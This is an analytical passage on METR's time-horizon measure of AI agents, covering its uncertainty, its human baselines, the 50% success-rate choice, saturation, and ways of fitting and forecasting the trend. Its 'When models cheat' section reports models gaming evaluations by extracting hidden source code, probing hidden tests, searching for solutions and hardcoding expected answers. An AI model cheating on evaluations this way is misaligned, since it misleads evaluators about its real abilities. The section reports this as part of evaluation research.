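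The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter than *h* by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. The drop was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% estimate was a record, but the 80% estimate was about the same as for older models.

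The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third, so much of the average failure rate comes from tasks that the model can't do, not from inconsistent performance.

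A large job also isn't necessarily a long task in METR's sense. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because many people or agents could divide them up. Stripe's migration may have been partly like this, so it isn't good evidence of a time horizon of several months.

### The record from GPT-4 onward

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January on a larger set of 228 tasks. On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from January, before the correction. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), which took it from METR's page in April.

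| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Correction of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | Before |
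| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range | After |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts | No robust estimate | After |

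The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is more than 40 times the upper end of GPT-4's, so the long-run growth is far larger than the uncertainty. The uncertainty matters more when comparing neighbouring models, since GPT-5's interval overlaps those for o3 and Opus 4.5. Lee notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein said that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it".

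Changing the tasks can also move a horizon a long way. When METR switched to the larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models hadn't changed. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the fitted trend since 2023 became noticeably steeper. METR had added tasks from an existing collection as they passed its quality checks, without a strict rule about which kinds to include. It thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

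METR changed its harness at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and new harnesses to separate the effects. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes in the new harness, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Only GPT-4o and o3 had task scores that differed by a statistically significant amount, and both scored higher in the old harness. METR concluded that the harness explained a fairly small share of the overall change.

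### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI could soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Because a program has to score every task, the tasks leave little room for open-ended solutions or value judgments. None involves cooperating or competing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. By contrast, in the earlier example of splitting an invoice between two cards, an agent that tested its work by charging real customers would do damage that a later correct answer wouldn't undo.

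To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel, limited the agent's resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If this holds more widely, unrealistic tasks make today's tools look better than they are without greatly distorting the rate of improvement.

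This result may not hold more widely. Even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so comparing them can't show how fast models improve at work that no program can mark. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full range of work that software engineers do. METR also expects horizons to vary greatly between kinds of work, though its follow-up research on other fields found similar exponential growth from different starting levels.

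The reply to Witkin therefore works only for some purposes. Forecasters can learn a lot from the time horizon about roughly how fast tools are improving at self-contained programming, but a manager who expects a tool with a 12-hour horizon to handle 12-hour jobs in the billing system will probably be disappointed.

### Whose working time counts

Witkin also objects that METR's human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues used over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. That is a large effort, but it was spread across many tasks, and on HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer ones, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The testers were also unusual. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100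 universities.

A biased sample of testers could make the models' horizons look too short as well as too long. If METR's testers are faster than typical programmers, the horizons would be longer when measured in typical programmers' time. But the testers are unfamiliar with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon in contractor time would be between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours for a maintainer.

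At the company with the old billing system, an engineer who knows the system well might need four hours to make it split an invoice between two cards. At the same ratio, a contractor would need between 20 and 72 hours, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would fail more often than it succeeded. METR recommends thinking of its tasks as work for a new hire or freelancer with little or no background on the project.

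METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allows for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that no tester completed. Including this uncertainty made the intervals around the models' horizons 14% wider. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that half the testers give up on is harder than it appears from the successful times alone. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

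The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger testers for harder tasks. If it had, the hard tasks would seem shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating recent progress. The analysis is one person's blog post, and AI wrote most of the code, but he published the code so that others can check it.

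### The choice of a 50% success rate

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI forecasts, has objected that a 50% success rate is too low for useful work. METR also publishes horizons for an 80% success rate, and Witkin points out that these rise at a similar rate but are much shorter. Many companies would want a success rate closer to 99%.

METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately. It would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. The curve does produce a figure, but it depends too heavily on the slope to be believable as a measurement. Kwa and colleagues found a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. With that gap, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, or about 84 seconds for a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With the wider gap that METR found for Claude Opus 4.5,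 it would be about 2,600 times shorter, or 7 seconds.

METR expects the horizon at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That is reasonable for moderate rates but less safe near 100%, where the remaining failures may have unusual causes, as they did with self-driving cars. The 50% horizon is best for comparing models because it can be estimated most precisely, but it is a poor guide to what a company can leave unchecked unless wrong attempts do little harm and are easy to detect.

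### When models cheat

Reward hacking happens in evaluations as well as in training. When a model cheats in an evaluation, its time horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and people to flag possible cheating, and several reviewers then check the flagged runs. The method of counting changes the result only somewhat for most models, but it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result so much that METR didn't endorse any single figure.

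Notes from the Circus recounts that METR's report of 26 June 2026 gave three estimates of the model's time horizon. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR excluded the cheating attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The model cheated, for example, by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer and by using its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

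Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong for a company that wants working software. The other two options are harder to choose between because both rest on doubtful assumptions. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, but it may just have found an easier way. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on comparable attempts where it didn't cheat, but a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. The true figure could well lie between 11 and 71 hours, but that sixfold range is too wide to show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

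Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol have tried to cheat. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute said that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, according to Notes from the Circus. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others wrote expected answers directly into their code. If the amount of cheating varies between models, part of any apparent trend in horizons could come from changes in how much models cheat, or in how well METR detects it.

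### Why a saturated suite gives only a lower bound

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes, which give a lower limit, and some that it usually fails, which give an upper limit. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. This is why the interval is so wide, running from 5 hours to 66.

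Suppose a model solves all eight of a suite's longest tasks, each of which would take a person 16 hours. If its true success rate on such tasks were 69%, it would have about a 5% chance of solving all eight, so a lower rate is unlikely. If β is 0.6, a 69% success rate on 16-hour tasks means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. The results therefore suggest a horizon of at least 40 hours, but they fit a horizon of 400 hours just as well, because a model that strong would probably also solve all eight. Distinguishing between the two would require harder tasks, not more runs of the same eight.

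METR had been short of hard tasks for some time. Its original suite had 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the January update raised that to 31. METR reports that this lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the lengths of the others. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

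A chart of central estimates can therefore mislead as the tasks become too easy for the models. A reader might treat a very high value as precise and conclude that progress has suddenly accelerated. Another might see several models listed at "at least 16 hours" and conclude that progress has stopped, when it has continued beyond what the tasks can measure.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new results on the abilities of public models that matter for speeding up AI research and development. The post's title states its two main conclusions: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added tasks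 that would probably take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended.

Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, so progress hadn't halted while precise measurements were lacking in the middle of the year, at least on tasks that a program can check. This is evidence against the view that the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 was about to end. But estimates of how long people take are less certain for longer tasks, because it's hard to find people who will spend weeks on a task just to be timed.

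Models did worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. This task is close to real work at METR, and it involves judgments that no test suite can check, such as which ability is worth measuring and how a model might cheat. METR also asked the models to score philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people.

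The quality of the designs is less clear. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true only if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff, or if they refer to different models or designs. The first statement alone would suggest that this limitation has hardly changed, while the second describes a clear improvement over one year. However, a grade near a threshold is much less informative than a pass rate over hundreds of tasks.

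It is too early to infer a trend from those two grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, one of the computer scientists who made the comparison with self-driving cars, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. The results fit the argument that developers can fix testable failings sooner. They don't show how long the other failings will take to fix, because poor performance in November 2026 could be followed by either fast or slow improvement.

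Two days earlier, OpenAI had said that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing.

### The cost of building harder tests

It used to be fairly easy for benchmark designers to write questions that models couldn't answer. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand of the company Prime Intellect says that designers first used undergraduates to write them, then PhD students, and then experts in each field. Now the experts are sometimes slightly wrong, and models catch their mistakes. When every model fails a new question, the designer has to work out whether the question is hard or the answer key is wrong. Audits of SWE-bench show that this checking came too late for that benchmark.

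Longer tasks are also expensive to time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original time horizon mostly took contractors 8 hours or less. Suppose METR wanted to time three successful human attempts at a 40-hour task. If half the attempts failed, as on HCAST, and the failures took as long as the successes, METR would need about six attempts and 240 hours of work. At $150 an hour, a rate that METR has used for skilled AI work, one task would cost $36,000 and thirty tasks over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks or running the models.

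If horizons double every four months, spending that money on a suite with tasks ten times as long would keep it useful for only about 13 months longer than the old one. Experts would have to spend weeks on exercises instead of doing their own research, and the designers would have to guess at the start what would still be hard for models by the end. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR doubted that her colleagues could make enough new tasks of a similar kind to measure horizons through the end of 2026. She pointed to agents that had already built compilers and browsers, which are well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

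METR has also tried a measure that can't saturate in the same way. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI agents achieve the same amount of improvement. Agents tend to be cheaper for small gains, but people achieve more with large budgets. Because the score is based on the size of an improvement, a better model can keep scoring higher where a pass-or-fail test would have stopped at 100%.

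METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 steps. Based on interviews and an AI model's assessment of the steps, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300.

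These figures are rough, since METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain and the contest is a single task with an easily measured goal. But they include the work spent on ideas that fail, which took up most of the contestants' time, according to those METR interviewed. Pass rates leave this work out, because a designer who turns a contestant's success into a benchmark task has already told the model which idea is worth trying.

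## Fitting and extending a capability trend

METR estimates that the 50% time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. To predict when it will reach a full working week, a forecaster has to choose a curve, fit it to past data and extend it. The choices involved can change the predicted date by years, and a good fit to past data doesn't show which choices are right.

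### A straight line on a log scale

If a horizon doubles at regular intervals, its growth is exponential:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon on the starting date, *t* is the number of days since then and *D* is the doubling time in days. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the curve into a straight line with slope 1/*D*:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D

METR therefore plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date, so that going from 5 minutes to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 hours to 10 hours. It then fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With base-2 logarithms, the doubling time is one divided by the slope.

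Two models are enough for a crude estimate of the trend. Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after GPT-4 and had a horizon 91 times as long. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. But the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost the same horizon as the first, 3.6 minutes, and starting from it gives a doubling time of 116 days. Fitting a line through many models makes the result depend less on any one of them. METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

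### From five hours to a working week

A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, or 7.5 times Opus 4.5's horizon. Since log₂ 7.5 is 2.9, the horizon has to double 2.9 times, starting on 24 November 2025. A working year of 2,000 hours is 375 times the horizon, or 8.6 doublings. METR published doubling times for three periods, and each gives different dates:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | 40 hours | 2,000 hours |
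|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | June 2027 | June 2030 |

The dates for a working week are ten months apart, and those for a working year are about two and a half years apart. An error in the doubling time repeats with every doubling, so it matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

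An error in the starting point shifts every forecast date by the same amount, however distant the date. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the 40-hour horizon arrives in April 2027 from the lower figure and in July 2026 from the higher one, a gap of nine months. The gap is the same for the 2,000-hour horizon. Better measurement of the latest model would therefore help a forecast for next year much more than one for 2030.

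The earliest date in the table has passed, but it is unclear whether a model met it, because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above or below 40 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

### Which years and which models

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. This excludes both its estimate for models since 2024 (89 days) and its estimate for models since 2019 (196 days). The interval accounts for variation in the sample of tasks and attempts, but not for the choice of starting year, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the trend.

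Trends fitted to short periods are also more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR moved to its larger task suite, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Errors in measuring how long people take on the tasks hardly affect the long trend, but they could matter for the shorter one. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the main researchers behind the horizon work, cites a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimated times for the longest tasks are consistently too high or too low.

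*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of the benchmark, accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that noise hides it over shorter periods. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

A longer period can hide a real change in the growth rate by averaging over it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Someone who accepts that argument should use the short period for next year's forecast and something closer to the long one after that. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research might use the short period throughout. The choice depends on what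 the forecaster thinks is driving progress, which can't be determined from the trend data alone.

Forecasters also have to decide which models to include. METR fits its trend to models that had the longest horizon when they came out. This suits a question about the best available tool, but it introduces a small bias, since a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement happened to come out high. Release schedules also affect an ordinary fit, because a year with ten small upgrades gets ten times the weight of a year with one large upgrade. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by preparing its data in four ways. One version uses only record-setting models, and another uses only the main numbered releases from three companies. The other two use a value for every day, either carrying the last record forward or drawing a line between records. The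 broad conclusions were the same in all four.

### Eight curves and a test on later data

A straight line on a log scale is one possible shape for a capability trend. Epoch AI compared eight shapes using four measures of capability: METR's time horizon, an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. In the formulas below, *y* is either the logarithm of the time horizon or the value of an index, and *t* is time.

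| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A possible jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a breakpoint | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
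| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by *p* |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, work through a problem in text before giving an answer.

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to test how well each curve predicted later results. For METR's time horizons, it fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 and measured the curve's error on later models. It then added the next model, refitted every curve, and repeated this to the end of the data. Its main score was the average error on models released within six months of the last one in the fit.

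Since 2023, progress on three of the four measures had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change might not have shown up in the data.

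For any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the best. Epoch AI checked how stable the ranking was by dropping single models, or stretches of days, and counting how often another curve did better. It concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. This matters little for a forecast six months ahead, because the top curves give nearly the same result, but three years ahead one of them might give an infinite horizon.

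As an example of how much such shapes matter, the researcher quoted above cites a model by the AI Futures Project in which a single parameter, for how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder, can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The worked projection shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in January 2028 and becomes infinite less than two years later. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in mid-2030. A forecaster looking at three noisy doublings would struggle to tell these cases apart.

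### The case for an S-curve

None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a curve with one deserves equal consideration. An S-curve, or logistic curve, rises almost exponentially at first, then roughly in a straight line, and finally levels off:

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

*K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed, and *m* is the inflection point, the date when growth stops accelerating and the curve is at half its ceiling. METR had also tried an S-curve and placed the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and got an inflection date of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

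The disagreement comes partly from the scale. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas this S-curve is fitted to minimise errors in minutes, which gives the last few models the most influence. A curve that put GPT-4's original horizon of 5.4 minutes at zero would add about 29 to the total squared error, while a curve that missed GPT-5's 138 minutes by only 10% would add about 190. The fit in minutes therefore mostly describes 2025, when growth looked fairly straight.

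Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect levelling off. In their fuller model, total capability is the skill of the base model multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. They prove that multiplying several S-curves, each starting after the last, can produce growth that looks exponential until the final curve flattens. On their estimates, the base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. After that, only a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would sustain the growth, so anyone who expects the exponential to continue has to expect such breakthroughs to keep arriving.

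The model is weaker as a forecast because it has more parameters than METR's line and its creators judged it on the same data they fitted it to. They don't claim otherwise, and they describe continued exponential growth as plausible.

The ceiling is the least certain part of any such fit. Well below the ceiling, the S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, K · e^(r(t − m)). Doubling *K* and moving *m* later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged, so early data fit a low, early ceiling about as well as a high, late one.

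Two S-curves can start out along the same exponential even if one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other has a ceiling of 10,000. When the exponential reaches 320 minutes, the first curve is at 304 minutes and the second is just under 320. That 5% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's estimates. By the time the exponential reaches 2,000 hours, the first curve is at 95 hours and the second is at 1,667.

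Even at half its ceiling, an S-curve is only a factor of two below the exponential, which is about the usual error in each direction for a single METR estimate. This makes a ceiling easy to misjudge, as Ge and colleagues' simpler fit shows. It puts the inflection in June 2025, between record horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of very roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite.

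That doesn't rule out a higher ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's results up to December 2025: a straight line in log terms, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four predicted about equally well whether individual attempts succeeded. The first three eventually cross any threshold, but the fourth almost never reaches a horizon of one month. A critic replied that some of these shapes would fit poorly if the data went back to 2019. Adding the older AI models still left the four with nearly the same scores.

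### Error bands that widen with distance

A new training method may lift every later model, so that future growth starts from a higher level. Fitting a line with an uncertainty band of constant width doesn't allow for this. It assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others, and so predicts that the next model will fall back towards the line.

A random walk with drift allows for this. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used the model to forecast the costs of technologies and checked its error bands against historical records. Applied to time horizons, it is

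log₂ H(t + 1) = log₂ H(t) + μ + ε

where μ is the average number of doublings in each period and ε is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Nothing pulls the horizon back to an old line. If *m* past periods supply the estimate of μ, the variance of the forecast error after *k* periods is

σ²(k + k²/m)

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true average rate, and it grows with the square of the forecast distance because the same error is added in every period.

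Suppose the horizon has grown by an average of 0.7 doublings a quarter over 11 quarters, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 doublings for illustration. A year ahead, the forecast error has a standard deviation of about 1.2 doublings, so a 95% band runs from a fifth of the central forecast to five times it. Three years ahead, the standard deviation is 2.5 doublings, and the band runs from a thirtieth of the central forecast to 30 times it. By then, uncertainty about the average growth rate contributes slightly more to the error than the quarterly shocks do.

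Even bands this wide would rule out a return to the horizons of 2023, and would let a company estimate roughly how likely a tool is to reach a given level by a given year. But they are reliable only if future shocks resemble past ones. A ceiling on capability would make progress slower than past shocks suggest, and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development would make it faster.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

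A capability index gets round the short useful life of any single benchmark by joining many together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − B))

where *C* is the model's capability, *B* is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ here is the S-shaped logistic function. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Their first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

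The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so B is two units above A. On the harder one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A on the index, although A would have scored close to zero on the harder benchmark and C close to 100% on the easier one.

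Ho and colleagues gave the method no information about dates, yet the best models' capability rose in a fairly straight line at about 0.55 units a year. The index also closely tracked the logarithm of METR's horizon. By their conversion, 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. This is some evidence that the horizon trend doesn't depend entirely on METR's own tasks.

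It is weaker support than two independent measurements would be, since both rely heavily on mathematics, programming and other work that is easy to score. The method found an acceleration in April 2024, with the later slope 1.95 times the earlier one, but it also found one 38% of the time on average in simulated data that contained none. A straight line fitted in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year.

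A single number also leaves out differences that matter to users of coding tools. On SWE-bench Verified, the index predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably because Anthropic had optimised its models more for code. Gaps between kinds of work can be far larger. According to METR, horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. At a doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about two years of progress. A coding agent that has to check a web page by viewing it and clicking through it could lag well behind the headline trend.

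### Whether the units are equal

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but a model doesn't necessarily gain as much ability going from 130 to 140 on Epoch AI's index as it does going from 140 to 150. The logistic formula determines how big a gap in capability each gap in scores represents, and other formulas can fit benchmark scores equally well.

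Time horizons have this problem too, even though an hour is a fixed length, because the hours measure how long people take to do tasks, not how capable a model is. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids this absurd result and turns explosive growth into a nearly straight line. He thinks the index's gentle slope and the horizon's steep curve show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

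He also doubts that the index and the horizon independently confirm an acceleration in 2024. Designers write new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, or measure something that reasoning models are especially good at, steady improvement could look like an acceleration on both scales.

The objection is sound for claims about amounts, such as "this year's progress was twice last year's". These depend on the scale, and so does Epoch AI's finding that three measures accelerated. The objection matters much less for forecasts of a specific event, such as a tool completing 80% of FeatureBench by the end of 2027, because stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change when that happens. A forecaster can use whichever scale has made past progress easiest to predict, without claiming that its units are real, as long as the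 forecast is about something people can observe.

### From even odds to a reliable tool

The projected 40-hour horizon was for a 50% success rate, so a forecaster interested in a more reliable tool has to convert it into a horizon for a higher success rate.

The simplest conversion comes from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, with time measured as the minutes a person would need. In statistics this is a constant hazard rate, the rule that governs radioactive decay. If *h* is the 50% horizon, then

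P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In general, an agent with half-life *h* succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *h* · log₂(1/*p*). Its 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 99% to 99.9% reliability, divides the horizon by about ten.

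Under this model, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 1.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or seven months later if the doubling time is 131 days. The 99% horizon takes 6.1 doublings, or a little over two years. This holds only if horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reports similar doubling times for two of them, 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%.

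Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model badly. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, so under the model its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, or 0.32 times as long. METR estimated it at 27 minutes, or 0.09 times as long. With a doubling time of 131 days, the shortfall equals nearly eight months of progress.

Ord has since given up the constant hazard rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve, the Weibull:

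P(success on a task of length t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task continues. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. A *k* of 0.6 would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, which is closer to the reported 27 minutes but still too high. Matching the reported pair would take a *k* of about 0.48. But Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models, which left Ord "pretty puzzled".

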